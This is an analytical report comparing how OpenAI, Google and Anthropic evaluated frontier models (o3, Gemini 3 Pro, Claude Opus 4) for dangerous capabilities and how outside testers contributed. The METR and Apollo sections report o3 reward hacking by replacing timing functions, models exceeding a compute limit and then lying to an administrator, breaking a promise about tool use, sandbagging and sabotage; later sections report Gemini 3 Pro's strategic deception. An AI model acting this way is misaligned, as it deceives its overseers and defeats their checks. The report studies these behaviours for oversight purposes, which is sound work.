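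OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that no standard required fine-tuning and that the company followed best practice and documented its methods openly. When Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, asked about the story a few days later, a spokesperson said that OpenAI's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that talk of reduced testing was not "very fair".

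OpenAI defended its pace more fully when it announced its new framework. It said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Slower, expert-led studies would check that those tests measured the right things. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. A model that differs little from its predecessor does not need six months of fresh study, and software can get through hundreds of test questions very quickly. But automated tests cover only the dangers their designers already have in mind, and they don't help much in finding the kind that GPT-4's testers took two months to notice.

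### New rules on the eve of the launch

OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework the day before it launched o3 and o4-mini, so its staff must have run most of their tests on the models before the public could read the rules SAG would use to judge the results.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had also left his role as head of preparedness about three weeks earlier, without a public announcement from OpenAI. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had brought all governance of preparedness work under SAG, which Sandhini Agarwal had led for two months. OpenAI does not name the group's other members in the framework.

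The revision did not obviously loosen the standards for biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI stopped grading some other risks. It would no longer test before a release for persuasion, which was the only reason for GPT-4o's Medium grade. It also split up the old autonomy category, in which it had rated o3-mini Medium in January. The only part of that category to keep thresholds was AI self-improvement. Acting alone over long periods, self-replication, undermining safeguards and "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test) became research categories, which OpenAI studies but has set no High or Critical thresholds for.

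Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found that safety experts disagreed about the update. One anonymous researcher thought it was sensible to handle persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service, because the risk is hard to measure before a release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI's testing instructions now mention fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if it plans to release a model's weights. OpenAI dropped its commitment to test fine-tuned models four days after the Financial Times reported that it was not keeping that commitment for newer models.

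### Why OpenAI rated both models below High

SAG reviewed the test results and found that neither model reached High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2025) published this finding in the system card on launch day. (The date on the company's web copy, 1 March 2024, is a mistake.)

OpenAI's closest risk judgment was in biology. It listed four tests, all sets of questions, and ran them on both the versions of the models it meant to launch and versions that almost never refuse. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every version scored below the experts' consensus score of 54%. Only one, an o3 with web access that almost never refuses, beat the median of 42% among 19 PhD scientists. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, no version reached the experts' consensus score of 80%, though both models beat the 80th-percentile scientist's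 score of 63%.

The other two tests had become too easy to reveal much about the models. Even GPT-4o, then almost a year old, beat the average human score on 350 virology questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its questions on the stages of a biological attack were nearing saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. It also wrote that several of its biology tests suggested its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with a known biological threat, and that it expected models to cross the threshold soon.

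These results fit a model just below the High threshold, but they do not rule out one just above it. Biologists had used o1 or judged its answers in earlier studies, but OpenAI reported no similar study of o3's abilities. Red teamers spent about a thousand hours on biological risk, but OpenAI used their conversations to test a safeguard. On the published evidence, OpenAI tested o3 in fewer ways than o1, even though o3 was more capable, which supports the complaint that its testing had become less thorough.

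The models had improved sharply in cybersecurity. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 68% of the college-level capture-the-flag challenges, compared with the 13% reported in o1's system card. OpenAI attributed the improvement to better tool use and longer working sessions. This makes it more likely that problems with tools and formats had lowered o1's scores, as its outside testers suspected.

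OpenAI still placed both models below High, mainly because neither could carry out a whole attack alone. OpenAI's most realistic test gave a model access to one machine in the simulated network of a small online shop. The model had to find an administrator's password on an unprotected server, use it to get into the shop's web server, and from there steal data in the cloud. Neither model managed this in 30 trials, even with a rough plan to follow. Both usually succeeded once the testers gave them part of the solution code.

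This is good evidence that the models could not automate attacks from start to finish. The evidence is weaker on the other route to High, finding and exploiting flaws. o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges. OpenAI wrote that the models had not succeeded "sufficiently" at these challenges, but did not say what score would have been sufficient.

In judging the risk of self-improvement, OpenAI relied on the models doing better at short, well-defined tasks than at real research. Both models scored almost perfectly on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews. But o3 reproduced only 44% of a set of code changes by OpenAI's engineers, and it scored 18%, lower than o1, on a test of replicating published AI papers.

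Since neither model was rated High, the framework did not require a Safeguards Report. OpenAI still added a reasoning monitor that checks conversations on biology and chemistry and can block the model's answers. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of 309 conversations that red teamers had flagged as unsafe. OpenAI noted that the simulation did not cover attackers who change their approach after a block, and said it relied on human monitoring for those cases.

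### METR: how long a task o3 could do

METR studied the models for 15 days. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives the period as three weeks, which would match if OpenAI counted only working days. METR received some of OpenAI's internal test results and help interpreting METR's own results. OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had access to early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints.

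METR's main measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length here means the time skilled people need, not the time the model takes. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt the same tasks. To find the time horizon, it fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the time people needed.

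This was about an hour and a half for o3 and about an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than two months before, reached 54 minutes on the same updated set of tasks, according to a forum discussion, *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*. One participant asked whether o3 had an unfair advantage, since METR let it process up to 16 million tokens (fragments of text) per task but limited Claude to 2 million. A METR employee replied that the extra tokens probably made little difference, because earlier models had stopped improving well before the limit, but conceded that this might be out of date.

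METR found that o3 was more capable than other public models and above the trend METR had projected, but this result is hard to translate into OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if it is as useful as a good mid-career research engineer. A model that completes 90-minute tasks half the time is clearly useful to a programmer, but whether it meets that test depends on how much research consists of such tasks.

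METR also found that o3 cheated in about 1% of all attempts by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) gives a figure of 0.7% for METR's main set of tasks. The rate was much higher on one task, speeding up a piece of code for graphics chips. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no running time. METR counted successful hacks as failures, which is fair, but a run in which o3 cheated does not show whether it could have done the task honestly.

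METR did not think its results indicated that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it was much less sure that tests like its own could establish whether it did. It saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's output, but said that it might miss sandbagging there and that reliable detection would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. It also said that outsiders can offer only limited assurance by testing a fully trained model, and suggested testing during development as well. METR wrote that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

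### Apollo Research: deception without catastrophe

Apollo again gave the models a goal to pursue in its scheming tests. Both scored lower than o1 but still deceived people in situations that resembled ordinary work. In one test, a model had 100 credits of computing power for an urgent job and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator who asked about the change that it had stayed within the original limit. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in return for administrator rights, and then used the tool.

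Apollo separately told the models to sabotage other AI systems, to measure how much damage they could do. o3 averaged 0.58, while o4-mini scored 0.17 and o3-mini 0.05. This was a large increase in ability, but the test did not measure whether o3 would attempt sabotage unprompted.

Apollo concluded that catastrophic harm from scheming was unlikely with either model. It thought smaller harms were possible without proper monitoring, such as a model hiding a mistake and leaving a user with faulty code. Apollo planned up to five runs of each sabotage test and reported the best one, so fewer runs tended to produce a lower score. Because of "operational constraints", it ran some tests only once. It also obtained no results for certain tests of o3. It therefore described its sabotage scores as a conservative lower bound.

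In an Apollo test designed to tempt models into sandbagging, o3 sometimes sandbagged even when Apollo had given it no goal. This was a reason to take METR's uncertainty seriously, though it does not mean that o3 held back in METR's or OpenAI's tests.

### Pattern Labs and the government institutes

Pattern Labs, a security company, tested the models on 36 hacking challenges that covered avoiding detection, attacking networks, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Its results appear here beside OpenAI's own capture-the-flag scores.

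| Hacking challenges | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, high-school level | 89% | 80% |
| OpenAI, college level | 68% | 55% |
| OpenAI, professional level | 59% | 41% |
| Pattern Labs, easy | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Pattern Labs, medium | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Pattern Labs, hard | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

o3 planned ahead to some extent, but it sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and abandoned its whole strategy. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Of the three published outside assessments, this gave the most direct support to SAG's finding, because it addressed a danger for which OpenAI had a threshold. With only four hard challenges, though, it left a good deal of uncertainty about the models' upper limits. OpenAI did not say how long Pattern Labs had or what limits it faced.

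The US and UK government institutes also had early access. Both tested for cyber and biological risks, and the UK institute also examined chemical risks, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI published none of their results in the card. This is the most important gap in the outside evidence, because OpenAI thought its models were closest to High in biology, which METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs did not test.

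### Whether outside findings affected the decision

OpenAI gave no sign in the card that an outside finding had changed SAG's determination, delayed the launch or led to a new safeguard. It cited its own tests to explain why the models were below High in each area. SAG may still have considered the outside findings. The outside testers' published conclusions were compatible with SAG's, so SAG had no disagreement to resolve.

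The new framework also left METR and Apollo with little influence, because they had mostly studied autonomy, deception and sandbagging, for which version 2 has no thresholds. Even a much more alarming result from Apollo would not by itself have made o3 a High model. A model's tendency to undermine safeguards matters formally once the model is High in some other area, because OpenAI must then show that its safeguards can withstand that tendency.

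Sandbagging could make every other test score misleading. Under its framework, OpenAI can respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. It published METR's warning that sandbagging might have gone unnoticed, but did not report taking either step for o3. That summer, an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that sandbagging by that model was unlikely, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

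### GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

METR had 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, compared with six months of testing for GPT-4. This was still longer than it had for its previous evaluation, of GPT-4.5, when it received an earlier checkpoint only a week before the February 2025 launch. METR published its findings on o3 and o4-mini the day the models were released, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's summary or wait two weeks, as they had for the government results on o1.

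OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, two days before o3, without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". Yet the company advertised large improvements over GPT-4o in coding and following instructions. Its policy promised published findings only for frontier releases, so leaving out the card did not break it. But the policy lets OpenAI decide which models count as frontier, and SAG settles doubtful cases. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models.

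The exemption may well have been justified for catastrophic risks, since o3 was more capable and OpenAI had rated it below High, but it was harder to defend for ordinary misuse. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, an AI red-teaming company, tested GPT-4.1 after the release and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. Without a system card, customers had no results from OpenAI to compare with that finding.

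## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro: when Google published its risk findings

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, saying that the release was only experimental. OpenAI justified GPT-4.1's missing system card by saying that the model was not at the frontier. Google could hardly have said the same of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most advanced model for complex tasks.

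### Three weeks without a model card

Google's head of product for Gemini gave this explanation to the news site TechCrunch on 3 April, according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI. Six days later, Google did not answer direct questions from Fortune magazine about whether the UK AI Security Institute had helped test the model. A spokesperson said only that Google had run its own tests before the release.

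Google published the model card on 16 April, together with a "preview" version that PauseAI considers essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without identifying them. Google updated the card again on 9 May to cover a newer version of the model. By then, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had a long section on dangerous capabilities. Google planned to publish its full technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available.

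The "experimental" explanation fits badly with what that card contains. Google ran its tests for weapons, AI research and deception on the experimental version from March and did not repeat them on the May version. It argued that the March results made it unlikely that the May version had reached a dangerous level. Google trusted those results enough to clear a later model, so it should have been able to publish them with the March version. It gave no dates for the tests, so it may not have finished all of them by 25 March. But it also wrote that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had already made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

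In an open letter in August 2025, a group of UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments it had made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they assess their models' risks, except where information is sensitive, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play. It is debatable whether Google's lateness broke this promise, because the companies set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The complaint about outsiders is stronger, because even in the May card Google reported only its own results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and left out those of the external testers.

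This left a gap on chemical weapons. Google published multiple-choice scores for chemistry but did not run open-ended chemistry tests, in which experts judge how useful a model's answers would be to an attacker. It noted that the outside testers covered chemistry, so the most informative evidence on chemical weapons probably came from them, and readers of the card could not see it.

### The early warning in cybersecurity

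At the time, Google set its alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs. If a model stayed under the thresholds, Google assumed that its next models would not reach a CCL before the next regular round of tests. This assumption depends on capabilities rising fairly smoothly, which Google calls approximate continuity. Google therefore tests on a schedule and runs extra tests after an exceptional jump in capability. With this method, a company doesn't have to repeat every test on every version, but it can end up clearing a new model based on tests of an older one.

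Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for a CCL called Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reached that level if it made high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper than they would be with the AI tools of 2024. Google measured progress towards the level with a new set of 50 challenges from an outside vendor. The challenges covered four skills: gathering information about a target, building hacking tools, using such tools, and staying hidden. The hard ones were at the level of an experienced professional.

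Google also ran an older set of capture-the-flag challenges, but used it only to judge whether the model could automate whole attacks. Google explained that a low score could not rule out Uplift Level 1, because the model might still speed up a human attacker in phases the challenges did not cover.

| Challenges solved by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older set, March version | 75 of 76 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
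| New set, March version | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| New set, May version | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

Google concluded that the March version had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL, because it failed most of the hard challenges. Google thought revisions over the next few months could produce a model that did. In response, it planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards. It also repeated some of the cyber tests on the May version, which performed about as well.

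The alert worked, because Google noticed a rising danger and began to prepare before it thought the model had become dangerous. But Google did not publish the score that triggers the alert, so readers cannot tell whether the March results put the model just above the alert threshold or already close to the CCL. Google also did not estimate how much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Pro would make an attack, although it had defined the CCL in terms of cost.

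### A weapons alert that went away

Google's next alert was for CBRN weapons. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published in August 2025, reported that Deep Think, a variant of Gemini 2.5 that reasons at greater length, had reached the alert threshold. At first Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, but further analysis convinced the company that it had not. Three months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold.

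Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on questions about laboratory work, especially on planning cloning experiments, and about as well on virology problems, so it was not obviously less capable in biology. The main change was in Google's definition of a dangerous capability, which it had rewritten in September. A model reached the old critical capability level (CCL) if it could significantly help someone with few resources use scientific protocols, and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. It reaches the new one if its help to attackers with low to medium resources would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google considers the new definition better calibrated to real-world harm.

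A good argument for the change is that a model can get better at biology questions without making an attack more likely, and a threshold that ignores this will raise false alarms. But expected harm is much harder to measure than ability. Google admits in the same report that its harm estimates for weapons scenarios are "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". It uses these estimates to decide which scenarios matter most and to get a rough idea of how much harm a model could add.

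To guard against this uncertainty, Google builds a safety margin into its decisions and applies safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL. It also kept safeguards against weapons misuse on Gemini 3 Pro, even though the alert was no longer in effect. Still, the new definition leaves more to the company's judgment and gives readers less to check it against. Google could have helped readers by also reporting whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert.

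### What Google found in Gemini 3 Pro

Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its CCLs and was acceptable to release.

| Area | Main evidence | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Accurate answers, but generally too little new or detailed information to help attackers much | Not reached | Not reached |
| Cybersecurity | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 simulated attacks | Reached | Not reached |
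| Harmful manipulation | No significant increase in its effect on people over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5 on some tasks | Not reached | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth | None given | Not reached |

This spared Google the safety case review that Google DeepMind (2025) had described in September.

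The closest judgment was in cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 hard challenges in the 50-challenge set, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. In two cases the model found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google took the cautious approach and counted both as solved, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

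Because that set was almost exhausted, Google relied on 13 new challenges, each simulating a full attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google called the results preliminary but used them to confirm that the model was below the CCL.

This is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out a serious attack alone, but Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns help to human attackers. A model that fails at the last stage of a simulated attack might still save an attacker a lot of work on the earlier stages. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google had made a similar point about its older tests. The objection is weaker here because the new challenges cover more kinds of attack. Google's security experts also reviewed the results before deciding. But Google did not report how far the model got in each simulation, which would have been more useful than the score of zero.

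Google tested for manipulation in a study of 610 people. OpenAI had by then stopped testing for persuasion before its releases. In Google's study, some participants talked with a chatbot, and others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Google told the chatbot to win participants over to a position and gave it a list of manipulative techniques it could use. It then measured changes in both groups' opinions and their willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition. On most measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had more effect than the flashcards, and Google found no significant difference between the two models. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google saw no sign that this made it more effective.

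Google assessed the risk from automated AI research with RE-Bench, seven machine-learning tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. It left out two tasks that need internet access. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two of the remaining five tasks and about the same on the rest. Google said the model's overall score was "substantially below" the alert threshold, but again did not publish the threshold.

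To reach the CCL for automation, a model would have to be able to fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at a similar cost. Google reasons that a model that does poorly on RE-Bench's narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up research as a whole. That seems right while scores stay low, but a high score would be much harder to interpret, because real research involves a lot that the benchmark leaves out.

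### Outside testers without names

Google asked independent specialist groups to test Gemini 3 Pro using methods they chose themselves. It did not say who the groups were or how many there were, calling them only "third party evaluator(s)". It did summarise their findings, which was an improvement on the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

On chemical and biological weapons, the external evaluators found that the model might save trained people time, but gave less trained people little help and sometimes hindered them. On radiological and nuclear weapons, they rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. In cybersecurity, they found that it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones.

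They also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers. Google reported this result under manipulation, but the test measured how readily the model produces harmful text, while the CCL concerns how far the model can change people's beliefs and behaviour.

Two of the outside findings were less favourable to Google. Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage. The outsiders thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way by itself. They also found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this might affect users in rare cases when the model works as an agent, but they thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not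 good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its situation.

Google's answer therefore depends on its own tests of stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case arguing that its models lack the ability to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, raises substantive new concerns that affect how widely that argument applies. It also warns that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives.

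Gemini 3 Pro also sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial environment, which could lead a model to underperform deliberately. Google looked for such underperformance and found none. Google's conclusion may well be correct, since the model passed only one stealth test in four, but Google should have explained it more fully.

The external testers tested a "similar earlier version" of the model, and Google concluded from its own tests that the final version was not materially more capable. Google also ran its full weapons-related tests on the earlier version, with limited extra checks on the final one. It did not disclose how long the external testers had, whether they could test the model without its safeguards, or whether they were free to publish their findings.

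Panoplia Laboratories, the only outside group Google named, had studied earlier models. It ran a randomised trial in which novices did biological laboratory work, some with help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found, coordinated and partly funded the trial. OpenAI had lacked this kind of evidence for o1. Google considered the preliminary results useful but did not report them.

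Google wrote that the outside findings "informed the CCL determination". It compared them with its own results and found that the two agreed in almost every area. It did not explain what it would have done if they had disagreed, or link any delay, new safeguard or changed conclusion to a particular outside finding. Outsiders may have somewhat influenced the safeguards, since Google uses feedback from internal and external red teams to improve them, but it gave no example from Gemini 3 Pro.

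Outsiders contributed most clearly to the design of the tests. An unnamed third party helped Google develop both sets of hacking challenges, including the 13 on which Google based its closest decision, but Google interpreted the results itself.

Google was also vague about who approved the release of Gemini 3 Pro. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, it had said that its Responsibility and Safety Council made release decisions, but for Gemini 3 Pro it referred only to "Google's internal decision making processes".

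### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, in two steps. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). At first only a group of trusted cyber defenders could use it, through Google's Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that these defenders received the model without its usual restrictions, and that it had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide.

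Google gave the public access to Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Readers had waited three weeks for such information about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, while the Gemini 3 Pro report was 25. Google assessed Argon against its CCLs and the lower Tracked Capability Levels it introduced in April. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although Argon was automating parts of the work. The report has separate sections, each about a page long, on independent outside testing for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. It has no such section for the loss-of-control thresholds, although outsiders' most worrying results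 on Gemini 3 Pro concerned deception and sabotage.

Argon's release is the only one discussed here in which the public could see Google hold a model back. The two-week restriction gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers could use the model. It does not show whose judgment led to the restriction, because either Google's own cyber results or a warning from outside testers would have been a good reason to give defenders access first.

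## Claude Opus 4: precautionary safeguards and advice not to deploy

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released o3. OpenAI had thought o3 was close to its threshold for biological weapons, but released it as a model below that threshold. Anthropic was similarly unsure about Opus 4, but applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, without having established that the model needed them. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Apollo Research had tested an earlier version of Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company.

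### Safeguards chosen in advance

A model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use a CBRN weapon. Anthropic assumes these people have funding and up to a year, and compares what they could do with the model to what they could have done with the online resources available in 2023.

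Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its main model of February 2025, far enough below this threshold for ASL-2, though the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet found that the model needed those protections. It wanted the safeguards ready before a model required them, and it wanted to start finding their faults.

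This early decision eased a problem that Williams and Freund later pointed out: a company is tempted to avoid a finding that would place a heavy burden on it. Anthropic had already accepted that burden, so its staff had less reason to argue down the test results. But the early decision also means that the results were not the only reason for using ASL-3. Anthropic would probably have launched a somewhat weaker Opus 4 under ASL-3 too.

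Anthropic's staff still followed the usual process, which the company's *System Card* (2025) describes. The Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, wrote a report, and a separate team reviewed and criticised it. The report included scores for every checkpoint, in case an earlier version had done better than the final one in some area. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer concluded that they could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but had not determined that it did. Anthropic called its use of the safeguards "precautionary" and "provisional", and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

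### What the planning trial could settle

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, in which a low enough score shows that the model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, in which a high enough score shows that it has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants.

The results of one trial with human participants were close to the threshold. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for people without Claude and 63% for people with Opus 4, each ±13 percentage points.

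Anthropic reports an improvement of 2.53 times. Its threat analysis had suggested that an improvement of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that one of five times or more would create significant additional risk. The result was therefore just below the lower threshold, and the margins of error are wide.

The smallest improvement consistent with these ranges is the bottom of the Opus 4 range divided by the top of the other group's range, or (63 − 13) ÷ (25 + 13) = 50 ÷ 38, about 1.3. The largest is the top of the Opus 4 range divided by the bottom of the other group's, or (63 + 13) ÷ (25 − 13) = 76 ÷ 12, about 6.3. So the true improvement could have been small or above even the higher line.

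This calculation probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because it assumes that both averages were wrong by the full margin in opposite directions. Anthropic also did not state what its margins mean. They may describe how much individual participants differed, in which case the averages are more precise than they look. With nine people in a group, the standard error of each average would be a third of 13, or about 4.3 points. The same calculation would then give a range from 2.0 to 3.3, which includes 2.8 but not five.

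On both readings, the trial shows neither that Opus 4 was below 2.8 nor that it had reached five. Anthropic's policy required it to strengthen its safeguards unless it could show that a model was below the threshold, so it had to apply ASL-3. If the policy had required stronger safeguards only once Anthropic could show that a model had crossed the threshold, it could have released Opus 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic had expected that there might be a long period when it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

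Under the second rule, this trial could hardly have led to stronger safeguards. The group without Claude averaged 25%, so even if everyone with Opus 4 had scored perfectly, the improvement would have been only fourfold. Anthropic's alternative threshold for significant risk was a gain of 80 percentage points, but the largest possible gain from 25% was 75 points. Anthropic based these thresholds on its analysis of real attacks, not on the trial's scoring, which may explain the mismatch.

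Opus 4 was arguably less dangerous than the ratio suggests. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic acknowledged that such trials are a weak substitute for real conditions, and kept a similar threshold to be cautious. Because of this caution, safeguards may stay in place for a long time on thin evidence and sometimes get in the way of legitimate biologists. Still, wrongly blocking some biology questions is a much smaller mistake than helping someone build a weapon.

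### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic applied the same policy to Sonnet 4 and decided that it had ruled out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic had weaker evidence for this than for its judgment that Opus 4 was a borderline case.

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
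| First virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Concern from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, with a margin of 11 points. Taken at face value, the margins allow an improvement of 0.8 to 4.4 times, so they don't rule out a result above 2.8 for Sonnet 4 either. If the margins instead describe differences between participants, the range is only 1.3 to 2.2 times, and Anthropic's two decisions fit its rule well. One sentence explaining the margins would have let readers check whether Anthropic treated its two models consistently.

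Anthropic's interpretation of the virology results is harder to defend. The tasks tested whether a model, working with tools, could complete the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on the first task. Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in marks on both tasks, which requires more evaluation under Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic described Sonnet 4 as below the rule-in mark, but ruling out ASL-3 required a score below the rule-out mark.

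Anthropic also had evidence from Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the models over three days and found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The planning trial, though, used an earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic may well have been right to keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, but it relied on overall judgment more than its talk of "ruling out" suggests.

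Some results also suggested that Opus 4 posed a lower risk. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. No Claude model could design DNA fragments that both assembled properly and got past gene-synthesis companies' screening.

Several of the specialists Anthropic hired to probe Opus 4 reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before, and Anthropic cited this among its reasons for applying ASL-3. The US and UK government institutes also tested Opus 4 before its release, for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy risks, but Anthropic published neither their results nor how long they had to test the model. These omissions matter most for chemical weapons, because Anthropic ran no specific tests of its own for them and relied partly on the institutes' analysis.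 Anthropic left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gave the company only high-level scores and guidance.

Anthropic also had to rule out the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, and was confident that it could. An outside bioengineering expert spent two days with versions of the model and found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been well short of ASL-4.

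### How strong the safeguards had to be

The policy required ASL-3 safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, but did not define how robust. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that nobody could yet give a well-founded numerical estimate of the risk. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone build a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in their way. It acknowledged that others might interpret the standard more strictly.

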